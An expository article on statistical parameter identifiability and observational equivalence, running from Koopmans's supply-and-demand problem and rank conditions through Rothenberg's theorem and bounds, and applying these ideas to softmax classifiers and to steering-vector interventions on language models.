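# Parameter identifiability and observational equivalence, from statistical models to interventions on neural networks

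## What a statistical model, a parameter and an intervention on a network are

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of a stated kind of data would determine its value. Identifiability fails when two or more values would produce data with the same probability distribution, because no amount of that data could then distinguish between them. Economists named the idea and first stated it in general form in the 1940s, while trying to tell supply curves from demand curves. Researchers have since applied it in biology, causal inference and, recently, the study of artificial neural networks.

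The simplest case has one measured quantity and two unknowns. Water runs into a tank at *a* litres an hour and drains out at *b* litres an hour. The only instrument is a gauge that shows the hourly change in the contents, *X*, with random error, so that *X* is normally distributed with mean *a* − *b* and some variance σ². Suppose the readings average −2. Then *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would explain them, as would *a* = 5 and *b* = 7, or any other pair with the same difference. More readings would give a more precise estimate of *a* − *b*, but they would not show which pair is correct.

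Dufour and Hsiao (2008) use the same example, without the plumbing, in their dictionary of economics entry *identification*. The variance of X can still be learned even though a and b cannot, so identification can fail for some unknowns and not others. They also show that an outside assumption can make a and b learnable. If b = 3a, for example, a difference of −2 implies that a = 1 and b = 3. Another option is to change what one measures. Plugging the drain and reading the gauge again gives a directly.

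Franklin Fisher notes in *Statistical Identifiability* that the problem remains even if X is a constant, as with a gauge that always reads −2, so randomness does not cause it. Fisher adds that someone fitting the model would find that the likelihood (the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknowns) has a level ridge instead of a single highest point. The ridge runs along the line where a − b equals the average reading.

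Rounding error in a computer can hide the ridge. Fisher imagines two readings which, because of rounding, the analyst takes to have means 0.99a − 1.01b and 1.01a − 0.99b. The two equations now have a unique solution. Readings of −2.1 and −1.9 give a = 4 and b = 6, which looks plausible. If the readings are swapped, the solution becomes a = −6 and b = −4, which would mean the tank has a negative inflow. In both cases a − b is −2. Fisher calculates that the variance of the estimate of a is about 2,500 times that of the average reading. Even without that large variance, the estimate would be meaningless, because it exists only as a result of the rounding.

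### Models, parameters and inputs

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions for the observations, each labelled by a parameter value. *A Useful Algebraic System of Statistical Models* (2015) reports broad agreement on defining a model in this way, as a set of parameter points with a function that assigns a distribution to each point. Ronald Fisher was the first in statistics to use the word "parameter" for such a label, according to *A geometrical perspective on parametric psychometric models* (2024).

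When an observation can take only k different values, a distribution is a list of k non-negative numbers that add up to one, and a statistical model is a set of such lists. The University of Bath's *Chapter 3 Statistical models* builds up the definition from this case, which also covers language models.

For the tank, the parameter is the triple (a, b, σ²) and the model is the set of all normal distributions. Each distribution corresponds to infinitely many triples. If we instead parameterize the same set by (m, σ²), where m is the mean, each distribution corresponds to exactly one pair. The pair is enough to predict the gauge reading, but not to predict what happens after the drain is plugged, because that depends on a, which the pair leaves out.

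Most models also have inputs. We write p(y | x; θ) for the distribution of the outcome y when the input is x and the parameter is θ. The bar marks x as given, and the semicolon sets off θ, which is unknown but the same for every observation. In the linear regression model in *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), y is normal with variance σ² and a mean that is a weighted sum of the inputs. With a single input and a constant term, that mean is β₀ + β₁x. The joint distribution of x and y is p(y | x; θ) times p(x). Since p(x) does not depend on θ, the data provide information about θ only through p(y | x; θ).

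Data reveal the distribution of an outcome y given x only at values in the support of x, which is roughly the set of values that x has some chance of taking. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives the example of an experimenter who chooses a temperature x and records an outcome y. Enough runs reveal the distribution of y at every temperature the laboratory can reach, but not at a million degrees. Suppose the mean of y is a linear function of temperature, β₀ + β₁x. If the laboratory can reach only x = 2, the experimenter learns β₀ + 2β₁ but neither coefficient separately. Two temperatures are enough to determine both coefficients, but using them to predict the outcome at a million degrees relies on the assumption that the relationship is still linear there.

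### Koopmans and the limits of infinite data

If σ is 1 in the tank example, the average of 100 readings is typically off by about 0.1 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01, but taking more readings does not reduce the uncertainty about a at all. Tjalling Koopmans, an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research institute for economics, based a method on this difference. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, proposed to assume that the exact distribution of the observations is already known, and then to work out which facts about the economy follow from it. Nobody ever has such knowledge, which Koopmans called "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". Assuming it removes sampling error, and whatever is still undetermined is a problem of identification.

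The leading example was a market in which an economist records the price p and quantity q of a good each period. Demand and supply are straight lines that shift up and down by random, unrecorded amounts. Suppose the average demand line is q = 10 − p and the average supply line is q = p − 2. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and passes the sum off as demand. The prankster then adds two fifths of the true demand equation to three fifths of the true supply equation and calls the result supply. The forged average lines are q = 6 − p/3 for demand and q = 2.8 + p/5 for supply. They still slope in the expected directions and cross where the true lines do, at a price of 6 and a quantity of 4. Every recorded price and quantity satisfies the forged pair as well as the true pair, once the unrecorded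 shifts are mixed in the same proportions.

The difference between the true equation and the false one matters as soon as somebody acts on the false one. If a government fixes the price at 3, the true equation predicts that buyers will want 7 units on average, while the false one predicts 5. Fixing a price is an intervention, which is an outside change to part of a system. The two equations make the same predictions about all data recorded without intervening, but different predictions about the result of this intervention.

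Koopmans's remedy was to use knowledge from outside the data. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but does not appear in the demand equation. Any mixture of the two equations then contains rainfall, so it cannot be mistaken for the demand equation. A mixture can still be mistaken for the supply equation, unless there is also reason to think that the random shifts in demand and supply are independent of each other. If rainfall has no effect on supply after all, demand is as undetermined as before. In the notation above, rainfall is x and the pair of price and quantity is y. Koopmans treated two accounts as equivalent when they give the same distribution of y for every possible value of x.

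The identifiability problem was recognized before it had that name. Lewbel dates it to 1915, when Philip Wright observed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Basse and Bojinov credit the term "identifiability" to Koopmans's 1949 article, but John Aldrich, in MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (I)*, places the term around 1945 and says that Koopmans's own exposition followed in the 1949 article. Researchers had met similar difficulties in psychology, attitude research and biometrics, but most of them were occupied with their own field.

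Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave the general formulation in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, building on concepts from Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, that did not depend on a finite list of parameters. In their terms, a structure is one fully specified account of how the data arise, consisting of a particular distribution for the hidden variables and particular equations linking them to the observed ones. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observations. A model is a set of structures, and a parameter is any function of the structure, such as a slope or the ratio of two slopes. Identification is the problem of recovering the structure, or at least the parameter, from the distribution of observations. Koopmans and Reiersol also warned that a researcher should adopt an assumption such as b = 3a because of prior knowledge, or perhaps for simplicity, but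 never because it makes the wanted quantity identifiable.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in stages, called layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and the weights usually stay fixed after that. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a particular input is its activation, which, unlike the weights, changes from one input to the next.

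In a language model, the input is a prompt, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is its logit. A language model is therefore a conditional distribution p(y | x; θ), with the prompt as x, the next token as y and the weights as θ.

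Softmax discards some information about the logits. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), which depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Someone who sees only the probabilities can therefore work out the difference between the logits but not their individual values.

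A researcher can intervene on a network by running it on a prompt up to some layer, changing the activation there, and running the remaining layers on the changed activation, with the weights left unchanged. One common change is to add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, intended to make the output more formal or more truthful, for example. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) write the new activation as h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is its strength.

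In a toy example, the activation is a pair of numbers (h₁, h₂), and the rest of the network turns it into the two logits h₁ − h₂ and 0. The activation (3, 1) gives the first token a probability of 0.88. Adding (−1, 0) lowers that to 0.73, and so does adding (0, 1). The two vectors have the same effect on the output from every starting activation and at any equal strength. The toy network's last layer discards information by construction. Proof and measurement are needed to determine whether the layers of a trained network discard anything comparable.

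### The parameter and the data

Basse and Bojinov reduce every identification problem to a set of candidates, an observation map and an estimand. The candidates are the possible states of affairs. The observation map takes each candidate to what one could learn about it from unlimited data. The estimand is the quantity one wants to learn, written as a function of the candidate. For the tank, a candidate is a triple (a, b, σ²), the observation map returns the normal distribution with mean a − b and variance σ², and the estimand might be a. For somebody trying to work out a network's weights from its behaviour, the candidates are settings of the weights, the observation map returns the next-token probabilities for every prompt in the support, and the estimand is the weights themselves.

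An intervention is harder to describe in these terms. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the steering vector itself as the parameter and compare vectors by the outputs they produce across all prompts and strengths. But the researcher who adds a vector already knows its entries, unlike the inflow of the tank. In the setting they study, the researcher can also observe activations at the layer where the vector is added, and subtracting the old activation from the new one gives exactly αv. Researchers presumably want to learn something else, such as which direction the network itself relies on when it produces formal text, and they need to define that quantity before anyone can check whether data determine it.

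The data must also be defined carefully. The logits for a given prompt hardly vary from run to run, so "unlimited data" has to mean more prompts and more intervention strengths, rather than more readings of one gauge as in the tank example. A researcher might record only the generated text, the probabilities, the logits, or activations at one or more layers, and might or might not be able to intervene elsewhere in the network. Two interventions can produce the same text but different activations. We therefore need to specify what counts as the parameter and what counts as the data when the object of study is an intervention on a network.

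## When a parameter of a conditional distribution is identifiable

P_θ is the distribution of the observations when the parameter has the value θ. In the standard definition, which Basse and Bojinov take from two widely used textbooks, θ is identifiable if the function from θ to P_θ is injective, meaning that for all θ and θ' in the set Θ of allowed values, if P_θ = P_θ', then θ = θ'. A single pair of different values with the same distribution therefore makes θ non-identifiable.

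Whether a parameter θ is identifiable depends on Θ, the set of values it is allowed to take. Suppose an observation is normal with mean θ² and variance 1. If θ can be any real number, it is not identifiable, because 2 and −2 both give a mean of 4. If we assume in advance that θ is not negative, it is identifiable, because each possible mean then comes from only one value of θ.

Two different density formulas can describe the same distribution. For example, the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1 gives every event the same probability whether or not the interval includes 1, because the chance of landing exactly on 1 is zero. Newey and McFadden, in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, therefore count two densities as different only if they differ with positive probability. They apply this to the Cauchy distribution with location μ and scale σ, a bell-shaped curve with tails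 so heavy that it has no mean. One divided by its density is a quadratic function of the observation. Different parameter values give different quadratics, which agree at no more than two points, and those points have probability zero. Both parameters are therefore identifiable, even though the sample average does not converge to μ.

Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the recorded data most probable, does converge to μ. Let θ₀ be the true value, and let r be the density under some other θ divided by the density under θ₀. The average of r under the true distribution is 1. Because −ln is strictly convex, the average of −ln r is greater than −ln 1 = 0 unless r is constant, and r is constant only if the two densities are the same. So if θ₀ is identifiable and the averages are finite, the expected log-likelihood is highest only at θ₀. If some θ' gives the same distribution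 as θ₀, the expected log-likelihood is equally high at θ', as on the ridge in the tank example. Newey and McFadden warn that other methods can need more than identifiability. Least squares, for instance, uses only the mean of y given x, so it cannot recover a parameter that affects only the variance.

### Adding inputs

When a model has inputs x, P_θ is the joint distribution of x and y. Its factor p(x) does not depend on θ, so it cancels from both sides of P_θ' = P_θ wherever it is positive. Thus θ is identifiable if no θ' other than θ gives p(y | x; θ') = p(y | x; θ) for almost every x. For each such x, the whole distributions of y must be equal. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability under p(x) is zero, so if x takes only a few values, each with positive probability, there are no exceptions.

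*Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on an article by the econometrician Thomas Rothenberg, gives the definitions for models without inputs and describes the extension to conditional models as straightforward. The algebra is easy, but the extension brings in the input distribution p(x), which does not appear in p(y | x; θ). To tell whether θ is identifiable, one therefore has to know which inputs occur as well as the formula for the model.

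Equivalently, the definition requires that for every θ' different from θ, the distributions of y under θ and θ' differ on some set of inputs with positive probability. That set can depend on θ'. In the temperature example, suppose the laboratory can reach x = 2 and x = 5. The pairs (β₀, β₁) = (1, 1) and (3, 0) both give a mean of 3 at x = 2, but at x = 5 they give means of 6 and 3. The pairs (1, 1) and (6, 0) agree at x = 5 and differ at x = 2.

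### One value or every value

A parameter is identifiable at a value θ₀ if no other value in Θ gives the same distribution. It is identifiable everywhere if this holds for every θ₀ in Θ, which means the map from parameter values to distributions is injective.

Newey and McFadden discuss a curve for which the distinction matters. The mean of y is α + βx^γ, where x is positive and α, β and γ are all unknown. If the true β and γ are both nonzero, the curve for any other parameter value meets the true curve at no more than three values of x. The parameters are therefore identified if x takes more than three values with positive probability. Identification can fail if x takes too few values. For example, if x is only ever 1 or 2, the line with (α, β, γ) = (0, 1, 1) and the parabola with (2/3, 1/3, 2) both give means of 1 and 2. At x = 3 the means would be 3 and about 3.67.

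If the true β is zero, no choice of inputs makes the parameter identifiable. The curve is flat at α whatever the value of γ, so (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 2) both give a mean of 5 at every x. If the true γ is zero, x^γ is always 1 and the mean depends only on the sum α + β. With enough inputs, the parameter is therefore identifiable at (2, 3, 1) but not at (5, 0, 1) or (2, 3, 0).

Lewbel points out that nobody knows the true value in advance, so a proof of identifiability has to cover every value in Θ. A common compromise is to show only that the exceptions have zero volume in Θ, which economists call generic identification. The planes β = 0 and γ = 0 have zero volume in the three-dimensional space of (α, β, γ), but they can still matter, because β = 0 is the hypothesis that x has no effect, which is often the one being tested.

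### Functions of a parameter

Often one needs only part of θ or a quantity computed from it. Dufour and Hsiao call a function g(θ) identifiable if all observationally equivalent values of θ give the same value of g. In the tank example, a − b is identifiable but a is not.

The definition based on injectivity needs some adjustment here. Basse and Bojinov consider a regression in which the variance σ² is unknown and only the coefficients β are of interest. Each value of β corresponds to many distributions, one for each σ², so there is no function from β to distributions that could be injective. They therefore require that each distribution be compatible with only one value of β. The usual way to prove that g is identifiable is to write g(θ) as a function of the distribution of the observations, or of other quantities already known to be identifiable. To disprove it, one needs two equivalent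 values of θ with different values of g.

Sometimes only the ratio of two parameters is identifiable. A buyer purchases a product (y = 1) if βx is at least as large as a hidden threshold, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of a purchase is Φ(βx/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most t. Setting (β, σ) to (1, 2) gives the same probabilities as (3, 6) at every x. If x is not always zero, the ratio β/σ and the sign of β are identifiable, but β and σ themselves are not. Economists usually set σ to 1, which gives the probit model. This convention fixes the unit of β without adding any information about buyers.

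### Inputs that always move together

A farmer spreads fertilizer on many plots. Let x₁ be the kilograms of nitrogen on a plot, x₂ the kilograms of phosphate, and y the extra yield, with y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise. The farmer uses a ready-made mix with twice as much phosphate as nitrogen, so x₂ = 2x₁ on every plot. The mean of y is then (β₁ + 2β₂)x₁. Each kilogram of nitrogen, together with its two kilograms of phosphate, adds 5 units of yield whether (β₁, β₂) is (1, 2) or (3, 1). These two pairs are observationally equivalent, as are all others with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5.

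A plot with one kilogram of nitrogen and no phosphate would distinguish (1, 2) from (3, 1), because its mean extra yield would be 1 under the first and 3 under the second. If even one plot in a thousand is treated this way and others get the mix, both coefficients are identifiable, although estimating them well might take a very large number of plots. If the farmer only ever uses the mix, the farmer can learn only β₁ + 2β₂, even from unlimited data, but that is enough to predict the effect of using more of the mix.

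Suppose that y, given k inputs x, is normal with mean xᵀβ, a weighted sum of the inputs. Then β is identifiable if and only if the matrix E[xxᵀ], whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ, is nonsingular, meaning that it has rank k. Let δ = β' − β be the difference between two coefficient vectors. They give the same distribution of y exactly when xᵀδ = 0 for almost every x that occurs. Since squares can't be negative, this happens exactly when the average of (xᵀδ)², which equals δᵀE[xxᵀ]δ, is zero. Some nonzero δ makes it zero exactly when E[xxᵀ] is singular. For β to be identifiable, then, the inputs must not all lie on a flat surface through the origin with fewer than k dimensions, such as a line when k = 2. If we measure nitrogen in units that make E[x₁²] = 1, the farmer's matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its determinant is 1·4 − 2·2 = 0, and its rank is 1 instead of 2.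 Its null space contains δ = (2, −1), which leads from the coefficient vector (1, 2) to (3, 1).

When the rank is too low, some combinations of coefficients may still be identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao show that cᵀβ is identifiable exactly when c is XᵀX times some vector d, where each row of X holds the inputs of one observation. With unlimited data, E[xxᵀ] takes the place of XᵀX. The farmer's matrix times (d₁, d₂) is (d₁ + 2d₂) times (1, 2), so only β₁ + 2β₂ and its multiples are identifiable. The variance of the noise is identifiable too.

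Software may return an answer even when the rank is too low. The least-squares equations then have infinitely many solutions, and Dufour and Hsiao explain that each generalized inverse of the matrix, a substitute for the inverse it lacks, amounts to a different extra restriction on β. One common choice gives the shortest vector that fits. With unlimited data, the farmer would get (1, 2) from this choice even if the true β were (3, 1). A program that drops the phosphate column would return (5, 0).

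In a linear model, if β is not identifiable at one value, it is not identifiable at any value, because adding the same δ to any β leaves the mean of y unchanged. The rank condition also ensures identifiability in some nonlinear models. Newey and McFadden use it for probit with σ = 1. If xᵀβ' differs from xᵀβ with positive probability, the purchase probabilities differ too, because Φ is strictly increasing. For other nonlinear models, a similar condition on the Fisher information matrix rules out equivalent values only near the true one.

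### The softmax classifier

In a softmax classifier, the logit for class j is a linear function of the input x, oⱼ = wⱼᵀx + bⱼ, where wⱼ is a weight vector and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. As in the two-token vocabulary, adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* explains that, for any number of classes, adding c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each probability by exp(c).

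Adding the same vector a to the weights of every class raises every logit for an input x by aᵀx. This amount depends on x but not on the class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. A constant added to every bias also cancels. Unlike in the fertilizer example, no input distinguishes the old weights from the new ones, whether or not it occurs in the data.

The differences wᵢ − wⱼ and bᵢ − bⱼ between classes i and j, however, are identifiable if x, with an extra entry fixed at 1 for the bias, satisfies the rank condition. The logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities equals oᵢ − oⱼ, or (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀx + (bᵢ − bⱼ), so the probabilities determine this linear function of x and, under the rank condition, its coefficients. The common shift is then the only ambiguity, because two parameter settings with the same differences can differ only by one vector added to every class's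 weights and one constant added to every bias.

The chapter's classifier for clothing images has 784 pixels and 10 classes, so it has 7,840 weights and 10 biases. The common shift has 785 free numbers, so at most 7,065 independent combinations of the 7,850 parameters are identifiable. Fewer would be identifiable if some pixel were zero in every image, because the data would then provide no information about that pixel's ten weights. Adding an image with that pixel lit would provide information about the differences between those weights, but not about a shift common to all ten.

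Training returns one particular set of weights even when many sets give the same model. An exercise in *Softmax Regression* starts from a model with one input x and two classes, in which the first class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − x))). Any weights with w₁ − w₂ = −1 and biases with b₁ − b₂ = 2 reproduce it. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, always changes w₁ and w₂ by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum keeps its starting value while the data determine their difference. The same holds for the biases. If training starts with all four numbers at zero and converges to this model, it must end at w₁ = −½, w₂ = ½, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1. If both weights had started at 3, they would have ended at 2.5 and 3.5.

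Fixing one logit removes the ambiguity. In another of the chapter's exercises, a shopper picks apples or oranges with probabilities given by a softmax over their scores (the logits). Scores of 1 and 0 give apples a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 3 and 2. If the shopper can also pick neither, and the model sets the score of that option to 0, the probability of picking neither is 0.21 with the first pair of scores and 0.04 with the second. Both fruit scores are now identifiable relative to the score for picking neither.

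### The wording of a 2026 definition

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) apply these ideas to language models in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of their paper on steering vectors. Under their Definition 1, a parameter θ in a model p(y | x; θ) is identifiable if, for any θ' ≠ θ, "there exists a distribution over observations (x, y)" such that p(y | x; θ) ≠ p(y | x; θ'). Here "for any" must mean "for every", since a parameter that could be distinguished from only one alternative would hardly count as identifiable. The definition concerns a single value θ, so injectivity requires it to hold at every θ.

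The phrase "there exists a distribution" is harder to interpret. Since θ already fixes p(y | x), only p(x) is left to choose. If p(x) must be the distribution that produced the data, there is nothing to choose, and Definition 1 is the same as the conditional definition given earlier. If p(x) can be any distribution, then θ is identifiable as long as, for every other θ', the distributions of y differ at some possible input, because p(x) can put all its probability on that input.

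The two readings give different answers for the farmer's regression. With p(x) as it is, x₂ always equals 2x₁, and (1, 2) is not identifiable because (3, 1) gives the same distribution. With p(x) free, (1, 2) is identifiable because any other pair differs from it in β₁ or β₂, and a plot treated with only nitrogen or only phosphate would show the difference. The softmax weights are non-identifiable on either reading, because the common shift does not change the output distribution for any input.

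Even if every two parameter values can be separated by some distribution of inputs, there may be no single distribution that separates them all. Suppose a lock has a continuous dial and opens only when the dial is exactly at θ, a number between 0 and 1. Setting the dial to θ separates θ from any other value θ'. But a distribution of dial settings can give positive probability to at most countably many settings. For every θ outside that set, the lock stays shut with probability one, so those values can't be told apart. This difficulty doesn't arise with prompts to a language model. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so there are only countably many, and a distribution that gives every prompt positive probability separates all the values that any prompt could separate.

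Venkatesh and Kurapath add an explanation that favours the reading with p(x) free. They call a steering vector v identifiable if no other vector, up to scaling, gives the same distribution of outputs "across all prompts and steering strengths". The input is now a prompt together with a strength, and "all prompts" includes strings of random tokens that nobody would type. But one of their assumptions concerns the prompts that do occur, and requires the support of p(x) to be "rich enough that different persona values induce distinguishable activation patterns", where a persona is a trait such as formality. This assumption does not reconcile the two readings, because it is about distinguishing traits by their activations, whereas Definition 1 is about distinguishing steering vectors by their outputs. The readings would coincide if p(x) assigned positive probability to every prompt and every range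 of strengths, provided the outputs vary continuously with the strength.

The words "up to scaling" change the estimand from v to a function of v, the line through the origin that contains it. If the researcher knows the strength, v and 2v generally give different outputs at the same strength, so they would be different parameters under Definition 1, but they are equivalent under the gloss. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow any nonzero multiple, including negative ones, so a vector that makes text more formal and its exact opposite count as the same direction.

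The choice of reading affects what a proof of non-identifiability must show. Suppose two steering vectors have the same effect on every prompt in ordinary English but different effects on strings of random tokens. If p(x) covers only ordinary English, neither vector is identifiable. If p(x) is free, this pair does not show that either vector is non-identifiable, because a random string would distinguish them. Showing that v is non-identifiable in the sense of the gloss requires a v' on a different line that has the same effect as v on every possible prompt and at every strength.

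## Local, partial and practical identifiability

Proving that θ₀ is identifiable requires ruling out every other value in Θ, which is often too hard in a nonlinear model. Ruling out only the nearby values is easier. A value θ₀ is locally identifiable if some neighbourhood of it contains no other value with the same distribution. For example, if an observation is normal with mean θ² and variance 1, then θ = 2 is locally identifiable, because the only equivalent value is −2, which lies outside the interval from 1 to 3. Full identifiability, also called global identifiability, implies local identifiability.

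Less contrived models can also be identifiable locally but not globally. Suppose half the bulbs in a warehouse fail at an average rate of one a year, the other half fail at twice that rate, and the two kinds look alike. Exchanging the two rates gives the same distribution of lifetimes, as *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022) points out for a mixture of this kind. The rates are still locally identifiable, because no other pair of rates close to the true pair gives that distribution.

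### Fisher information

The usual test for local identifiability uses the Fisher information matrix. For a single observation y, the score is the vector of slopes of ln p(y; θ) with respect to each parameter. In smooth models, its average under θ is zero. Entry (i, j) of the Fisher information matrix I(θ) is the average under θ of slope i times slope j. With one parameter, the matrix is a single number, the average squared slope. For example, if y is normal with mean m(θ) and variance 1, the score is (y − m(θ))m′(θ) and the information is m′(θ)².

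In the tank example, suppose σ is known to be 1. The slope with respect to the inflow a is X − (a − b), and the slope with respect to the outflow b is the negative of this. The matrix therefore has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its null space contains (1, 1), the direction in which both flows rise by the same amount.

If v is in the null space of I(θ), then vᵀI(θ)v = 0. This quantity is the average of (vᵀs)², where s is the score, and an average of squares is zero only if vᵀs is zero for almost every observation y. The log-likelihood of almost every y therefore has zero slope in the direction v, so a step of length ε in that direction changes it by an amount that shrinks faster than ε. In this sense, the data give no information about v to first order.

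The matrix I(θ) also measures how far apart nearby distributions are. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions runs from 0, when they are the same, to 1, when they do not overlap. For small ε, it is approximately ε²vᵀI(θ)v/8 between the distributions at θ and θ + εv.

In a linear regression with noise variance 1, the information matrix for β is E[xxᵀ], so the rank condition on the farmer's fertilizer is a special case of the condition on the information matrix. A researcher could also compute an information matrix for a steering vector by treating the vector's entries as the parameters.

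### Rothenberg's theorem

A point θ₀ is regular if the Fisher information matrix I(θ) has the same rank throughout some neighbourhood of θ₀. Rothenberg (1971) proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* that a regular point θ₀ is locally identifiable if and only if I(θ₀) is nonsingular.

The theorem also requires a smooth model. The 2022 *Identification in Parametric Models* lists the conditions: Θ must be open, every θ must give a proper density, and the set of possible observations must be the same for every θ. The density and its logarithm must be continuously differentiable in θ, and the entries of the information matrix must be finite and continuous.

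One half of the proof shows that I(θ₀) is singular if θ₀ is not locally identifiable. In that case, there are equivalent values arbitrarily close to θ₀. For each y, the log-likelihood is equal at θ₀ and at any of these values, so its slope along the line between them is zero somewhere between the two points. As the equivalent values approach θ₀, the directions of some sequence of these lines converge to a single direction. The slope at θ₀ in that direction is zero for every y, so I(θ₀) is singular.

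For the other half, suppose that I(θ₀) is singular and its rank is constant nearby. Every nearby point then also has a null direction, and we can choose these directions to vary continuously. Following them from θ₀ traces a curve along which the log-likelihood of every observation is constant, so every point on the curve is equivalent to θ₀. In the tank example, the curve is the line of pairs with the same a − b. If only θ₀ had a null direction, there would be no curve to follow, so the theorem is restricted to regular points. The restriction matters only when I(θ₀) is singular, because a continuous matrix that is nonsingular at a point is also nonsingular near it.

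When the mean is θ², the information is (2θ)² = 4θ². This is positive at every nonzero θ, so every nonzero θ is locally identifiable. We cannot tell from the information matrix that θ and −θ are equivalent, because the matrix depends only on slopes at one point.

When the mean is θ³, the information is 9θ⁴, which is zero at θ = 0. But different numbers have different cubes, so θ is globally identifiable, including at 0. The theorem applies only at regular points, and 0 is not regular because the rank is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. A singular information matrix is therefore not enough to prove non-identifiability. One also has to show that the rank is constant nearby or find another parameter value that gives the same distribution.

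The criterion can also give the wrong answer when the smoothness conditions fail. Suppose y is uniformly distributed between 0 and θ. Then θ is globally identifiable, because it is the upper end of the distribution. The density is 1/θ at every possible observation, so the score is always −1/θ. The 2022 note defines information as the variance of the score, which is zero here because the score is constant. The information is therefore zero at every θ, its rank is constant, and the criterion would wrongly imply that θ is not locally identifiable. The theorem does not apply because the set of possible observations depends on θ.

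Global identifiability needs stronger assumptions. The notes *Rothenberg (1971)* give two sufficient conditions. The first is that each parameter is the average of a known function of the observations, as the mean m of the gauge readings is. The second applies to exponential families, in which ln p(y; θ) is a sum of the parameters, each multiplied by a known function of y, plus a term in y alone and a term in θ alone. It requires the information matrix to be nonsingular throughout a convex set containing Θ. In linear models, local and global identifiability coincide because, as Dufour and Hsiao observe, a linear model has either no equivalent parameter values or infinitely many.

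### Identifiable with zero information

Zero information makes estimation slow even if the parameter is identifiable. When the mean is θ³, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the cube root of the average reading. If θ is 0, the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.1, so the estimate is off by the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46. With 10,000 readings the error is about 0.22, and with a million it is still 0.1. Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues derive the general rate in *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix* (2000). If the first s − 1 derivatives of the log-likelihood are zero at the true value and the next one is not, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2s)). Here s = 3, so halving the error takes 64 times as many readings, compared with four times as many in the usual case of s = 1.

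Their motivating example is a survey in which some answers are missing. Suppose incomes are normally distributed and a person's chance of reporting their income may depend on its size. One parameter measures this dependence, and when it is zero the information matrix is singular. If the variance of incomes is known and the parameter is near zero, a statistician may learn roughly how much to adjust the average reported income, but not whether to adjust it up or down. If the variance is unknown, a statistician using this model will attribute any departure from normality among the reported incomes to selective reporting, even if incomes were never normally distributed.

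Pacini (2023), in *On the Nonexistence of Finite-Variance Unbiased Estimators*, proves that when the information matrix has a zero eigenvalue, at least one parameter has no unbiased estimator with finite variance. Economists often encounter this problem when they add a parameter for a feature that may be absent, such as selective reporting or skewness, because the matrix can have a zero eigenvalue when the feature is absent.

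Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, calls identification irregular when a quantity is identifiable but its information is zero. Information is also zero when a quantity is not identifiable, so zero information does not show whether it is identifiable. Escanciano studies models in which the unknown is a function, such as the distribution of job prospects among unemployed workers. In one such model, the share of workers at risk of severe long-term unemployment is at best irregularly identified.

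### Bounds instead of a single value

Data may narrow down a quantity without determining it. Suppose one survey of a town finds that 60% of adults own a car, a second survey of other adults finds that 70% own a bicycle, and nobody was asked about both. Let t be the share who own both. Then 0.6 − t own only a car, 0.7 − t own only a bicycle, and the remaining t − 0.3 own neither. None of these shares can be negative, so t lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Every value in that range is consistent with both surveys, and surveying more people separately about cars and bicycles would not narrow the range.

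This is a case of the fixed-margins problem, which is to work out what can be inferred about the joint distribution of two variables from their separate distributions. If P(A) = x and P(B) = y, then P(A and B) lies between max(x + y − 1, 0) and min(x, y). Basse and Bojinov define the identification region of an estimand as the set of its values compatible with what we would learn from unlimited data. An estimand is identifiable if this region always contains exactly one value. If the region is larger but excludes some values that were possible in advance, the estimand is partially identified, or set identified.

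Extra assumptions can shrink the region to a point. If car and bicycle ownership are independent, t is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If everyone with a car also has a bicycle, t is 0.6. Basse and Bojinov distinguish assumptions by whether the data could ever refute them. The two surveys could have refuted the second assumption by finding more car owners than bicycle owners, but no pair of percentages could refute independence. Asking the same people about both cars and bicycles would test either assumption, but it would also reveal t without needing them.

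Missing answers give similar bounds. If 80% of a sample answer a yes-or-no question and half of them say yes, the share of yes in the whole population is between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on what the others would have said. If the answer can be any number, however large or small, even a few missing answers leave the population average completely undetermined.

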